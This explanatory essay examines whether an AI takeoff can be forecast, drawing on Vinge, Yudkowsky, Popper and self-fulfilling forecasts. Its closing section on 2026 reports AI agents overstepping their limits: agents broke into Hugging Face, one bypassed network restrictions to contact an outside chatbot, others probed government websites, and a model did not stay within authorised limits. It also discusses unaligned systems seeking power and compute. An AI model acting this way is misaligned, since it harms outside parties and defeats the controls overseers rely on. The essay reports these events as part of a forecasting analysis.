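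Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence. If a forecast already reflects everything its author knows, upward and downward revisions should cancel out on average. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists raised their average estimate of AI's importance in 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. A single rise doesn't show that the panellists are reacting too slowly, but if the next few surveys also show rises, they probably are, and anyone using their forecasts should adjust them further upward.

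For the sample question, how often the forecaster checks matters as much as the rule for revising. In the illustration with s at 0.4, the pace is 1.9 times its starting value one year before it reaches tenfold, 3.1 times six months before, and 4.8 times three months before. A forecaster who checked once a year could find that the pace had nearly doubled at one check and reached tenfold by the next. Checking every three months would give two or three clear readings during the rise, if companies released models often enough and the tests were still hard enough to measure them.

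## Whether feedback makes prediction impossible in principle

Feedback alone doesn't show that prediction is impossible, although some writers argue that once AI begins to improve itself, nobody could predict what follows, however good the data. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature far ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, because the loop corrects every departure from 20°C. A loop in AI research would amplify departures instead. Small errors would grow quickly if the loop were fast, which would shorten the forecast horizon, but forecasts could still be better than a guess.

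The argument that prediction is impossible therefore needs another premise. Writers have argued that nobody can foresee the actions of minds greater than ours, that nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it, and that people's reactions to a forecast make it wrong.

### Minds greater than ours

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, quotes his account of submitting a story about greatly amplified intelligence. The editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

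Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned this into a claim about the real future. He called the creation of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument has four steps:

1. Technology will produce minds greater than ours.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
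3. We cannot foresee what a greater mind will do.
4. Prediction therefore stops when such minds arrive.

Vinge accepted that superhuman intelligence might never arrive. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1993 were up to ten billion times too weak. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his idea on an email list, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked second a future in which engineers never learn to manage complex software, and so never build superhuman intelligence. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so that failure looks less likely than it did in 1998. Whether superhuman intelligence will arrive is therefore an ordinary forecasting question, on which evidence can accumulate.

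Greater minds also probably would not drive events alone. Hal Finney suggested in the debate that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could use them. Hanson replied that people have always had more ideas than they could carry out, and that how fast society absorbs change has long limited growth. Someone who knows how long a chip factory takes to build can therefore predict something about a world with greater minds. This limit becomes less reliable as AI systems take over more of the designing and building.

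We may be able to predict the outcome of a greater mind's actions even when we can't predict the actions themselves. If you could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but may still be able to predict who will win.

In Yudkowsky's example, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the best move he can see, so his guess is the same for either man. But he can still expect Kasparov to win, because he knows what Kasparov wants and believes that Kasparov can get it. If he gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, his chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about 1 in 10⁵², but he could reasonably be 95% sure that Kasparov will win.

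Arbital shows that a forecast of who will win a chess game contains information that forecasts of the individual moves lack. Its example is a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using your own probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

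This reasoning works for AI when the forecaster knows a system's goal and has good evidence of its ability. If developers ask a very capable system to make a training program run faster, they can expect a faster program without knowing how it will work. When the goal is unknown, as it could be if the alignment problem remains unsolved, the forecaster can predict much less, though Arbital argues that some inferences would remain. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. Energy and computing power are useful for many goals, so a forecaster might be more confident that a system will seek them than about what it will use them for.

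The chess example helps least with predicting speed. Knowing that Kasparov will win doesn't tell you whether he'll need 25 moves or 60, and a takeoff forecast is largely about how long the takeoff will take. The example also fails if two systems of similar strength have different goals.

Upper limits are also hard to forecast. Yudkowsky argued that a capable agent looks for opportunities its observers don't know about and ignores the bad ones, so surprises tend to increase what it can achieve, and any estimate of the most it could do is unreliable. He recognised that no evidence could refute such an appeal to unknown opportunities, which is a serious weakness. He also denied that it justifies certainty about extreme outcomes, such as a slightly superhuman system taking over the universe in five seconds. A forecaster can still set a minimum with some confidence, since a capable system pursuing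 a result should do at least as well as the best method people already know.

Finney made a similar point using the popular comparison of people facing greater minds to insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, which helps when a person tries to catch it. We might likewise predict a few things that matter to us about greater minds. Damien Sullivan, another participant, had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, but passengers can still predict where it will land.

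In the debate, Vinge restated his claim more mildly, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson complained that this meant little more than that superhumans will bring big changes, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how soon or how fast. The complaint is fair, but the milder claim is also much easier to believe, and it leaves room for rough forecasts. Vinge made some himself when he ranked his scenarios, though he called betting on them "really foolish".

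Forecasters may also improve. Michael Lorrey compared the Singularity to a horizon that moves away as observers become more capable. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to people who became greater than human themselves. But people who only consulted an AI forecaster might receive an accurate forecast without being able to check its reasoning, though they could still check the forecaster's track record.

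Even if every premise held, prediction would become impossible only once minds greater than ours were in charge. An intelligence explosion could start earlier, with millions of AI researchers of roughly human ability, and AI progress could reach ten times its 2026 pace before any system far exceeded human ability. This is easy to miss when the word "singularity" is used. In the growth equations described earlier, it means the date at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ord treats that date only as a sign that something the model omits must take over before then.

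### Discoveries that nobody has made

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion without assuming any superhuman minds. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* was the belief that history follows laws or patterns that reveal its future course. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his later judgement that his original arguments, which he had developed by 1935, showed historicism to be a poor method but did not refute it. He then offered what he considered a refutation. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets it out in five steps, and the first three are the ones that bear on forecasting:

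1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus relied on the knowledge of his day and could not know how later farmers would increase their harvests.

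New knowledge matters more for some questions than for others. Barring a catastrophe, the number of 60-year-olds in 2060 depends mainly on people who are already alive. Progress in AI depends far more directly on new knowledge, so Popper's first premise is strongest for AI.

Popper's second premise is true of the content of a discovery. "We cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow," he wrote, and anyone who could fully describe next year's best training method would already have it. He also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument about Deep Blue to AI systems that build their own successors. A system that could predict all of a better successor's choices would already be as capable as that successor, so even an automated laboratory could not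 predict in detail what its next systems would do.

The premise is much weaker as a claim about the rate of discovery. Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel costs without naming the inventions that would reduce them. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to predict when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to Yudkowsky, they did so in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec could extrapolate the growth of computing power without knowing how engineers would achieve it, but he could not use the same method to predict the software that was still missing.

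A rate of progress is easier to predict when many independent discoveries contribute to it than when it depends on one, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the content of the discoveries. Suppose that 100 possible improvements to AI each have an independent 30% chance of succeeding next year, and that each success adds one point to an index. The expected gain is 30 points, and there is about a 96% chance that the actual gain will be between 21 and 39. If all 100 points instead depend on one discovery with a 30% chance of success, the expected gain is still 30, but the actual gain will be either 0 or 100.

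Before fission was discovered, atomic power was like the second case, because it depended on one unknown property of nuclei. Recent AI progress looks closer to the first case, although reasoning models suggest that a single idea can change the pace. If automating the last research tasks required one missing insight, then by Popper's argument it would be very hard to predict when that automation would happen, even if benchmark scores had risen steadily.

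Popper himself allowed for predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough's example is an economist who predicts growth of 2% to 3% over the next year if the government makes specified tax cuts and no catastrophe occurs. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* contrasts such conditional predictions with the historicist's unconditional claim that something will happen. One can test a conditional prediction by creating its condition and watching for the result.

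Popper's argument is a good reason to reject claims that an AI takeoff is inevitable. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accused Kurzweil of this sort of unscientific historicism. They contrast Vinge's confidence with the position of Bostrom, who in 2009 made a similar forecast only on the condition that present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Popper's argument does not apply to a forecast of how fast research would accelerate after full automation, given a stated value of r. But such a forecast remains largely untested, because nobody can yet bring about full automation and observe the result.

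### Forecasts that change what they predict

McDonough describes another way a forecast can fail. Karl Marx predicted that capitalism would collapse because of its internal flaws, and published his reasons. Capitalists could then read about those flaws and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Nobody can show how much of the later change came from reading Marx, but his theory did not account for its own influence.

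A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. AI forecasts might do the same. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in an inevitable AI transformation puts competitors under pressure to achieve it first, which could make it happen sooner.

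A public forecast of human behaviour can be correct, even though people may read it and act in ways that change the outcome. Most forecasts don't have this effect because nobody with the power to change the outcome pays attention to them. A prominent forecast of an AI takeoff might, since a few companies and governments could change the outcome considerably.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction in advance. Suppose that announcing a probability p of an intelligence explosion makes companies more careful, so that the true probability becomes

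0.6 − 0.4p

| Announced probability | True probability after the reaction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 43% | 43% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 20% |

If a forecaster ignores the reaction and announces 60%, the true probability falls to 36%. The correct announcement satisfies p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.6 and p is about 0.43. If people react the same way each time, the forecaster can also find this number by trial and error. Announcing 36% raises the true probability to 46%, and announcing each new value in turn gives 42% and then 43%.

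A correct announcement exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true probability jump. The true probability can't be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%. Since the gap between the announced and true probabilities also changes without jumping, it must be zero at some announcement from 0% to 100%.

If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no figure that would be correct once announced. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 60%, but announcing any figure above 50% triggers a ban that cuts it to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or less is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The most accurate forecast is 50%, which is still ten percentage points too low.

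The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional figures, 60% without a ban and 10% with one. Both remain correct whatever the government does. Real governments are also unlikely to have such an exact trigger. If the chance of a ban rose steadily from zero when the forecaster announced 40% to 100% when the forecaster announced 60%, announcing about 46% would be correct. But a small error in the announcement would make the forecast much less accurate, because announcing 50% instead would lower the true probability to 35%.

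The 1954 results therefore refute the claim that feedback makes prediction impossible in principle, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how people will react. Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a different problem, because several different forecasts may be correct. A trusted authority could announce that Merton's bank had a 5% chance of failing, or a 95% chance, and be right either way.

### Warnings and pauses in 2026

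Vinge doubted that fear of AI would slow its development. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger, because each advance brings a competitive advantage and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Events in 2026 provided an early, limited test of this claim.

Calls for restraint followed warnings that AI was speeding up its own development. They included a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

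At least one pause was partly a response to a forecast. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach a "critical" level of hacking ability. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI may also have been reacting to a break-in at Hugging Face that its own agents had carried out only weeks before.

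The broader pauses followed incidents more directly. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed this pause to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. In both accounts, the company was reacting to something its systems had already done.

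OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI was responding to a test result, which is more concrete than a forecast and less harmful than an incident.

On this record, forecasts mostly led to appeals and promises, while incidents and tests stopped work. Their effects are hard to separate because an incident makes earlier warnings more believable, and a company that has heard the warnings may take an incident more seriously. A few months of events at a handful of companies can't show how large each effect was, but they suggest that a forecaster should spend more effort estimating the chance of a serious incident than worrying about how readers will react to a published probability.

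These pauses count against the strongest version of Vinge's claim, since companies voluntarily gave up some speed. They are weaker evidence that anyone can stop an acceleration. If progress would otherwise take 17 months to reach ten times its present pace, a two-week pause would add only about 3% to that time, and competitors could continue during the pause.

### Sorting the questions about a takeoff

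Yudkowsky expected that even a careful mathematical model of an intelligence explosion would give only rough yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions, not exact rates or dates. He thought one of those answers was that an explosion would happen. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't support a confident yes, but it is still useful to separate yes-or-no questions from questions about rates and dates.

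| Question | Possible forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task will the best model complete a year from now? | A range | Many separate improvements contribute to the trend |
| Will a much stronger system beat a weaker one at a task with a clear goal? | A confident "yes" | The forecaster knows what both systems are trying to do |
| How soon after full automation will progress reach ten times its 2026 pace? | A conditional range | The answer depends on r, on experiments and on the length of each round |
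| Will that happen by the end of 2029? | A conditional probability | It also depends on when automation arrives and whether anyone restricts it |
| Which discovery will remove the last bottleneck in AI research? | None in detail | Anyone who knew it fully would already have made it |
| What exactly will systems far beyond human ability do, and what is the most they could achieve? | None in detail | The forecaster can't follow their reasoning or list their options |

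A forecaster who needs a single probability can weight the forecast for each case by how likely that case is. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a long restriction on AI research, and that the chance of a tenfold pace by the end of 2029 is 2% with the restriction and 20% without it. The overall probability is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 20%, or 15.5%. If a severe incident then raised the chance of a restriction to 75%, it would fall to 6.5%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about how fast AI can improve.
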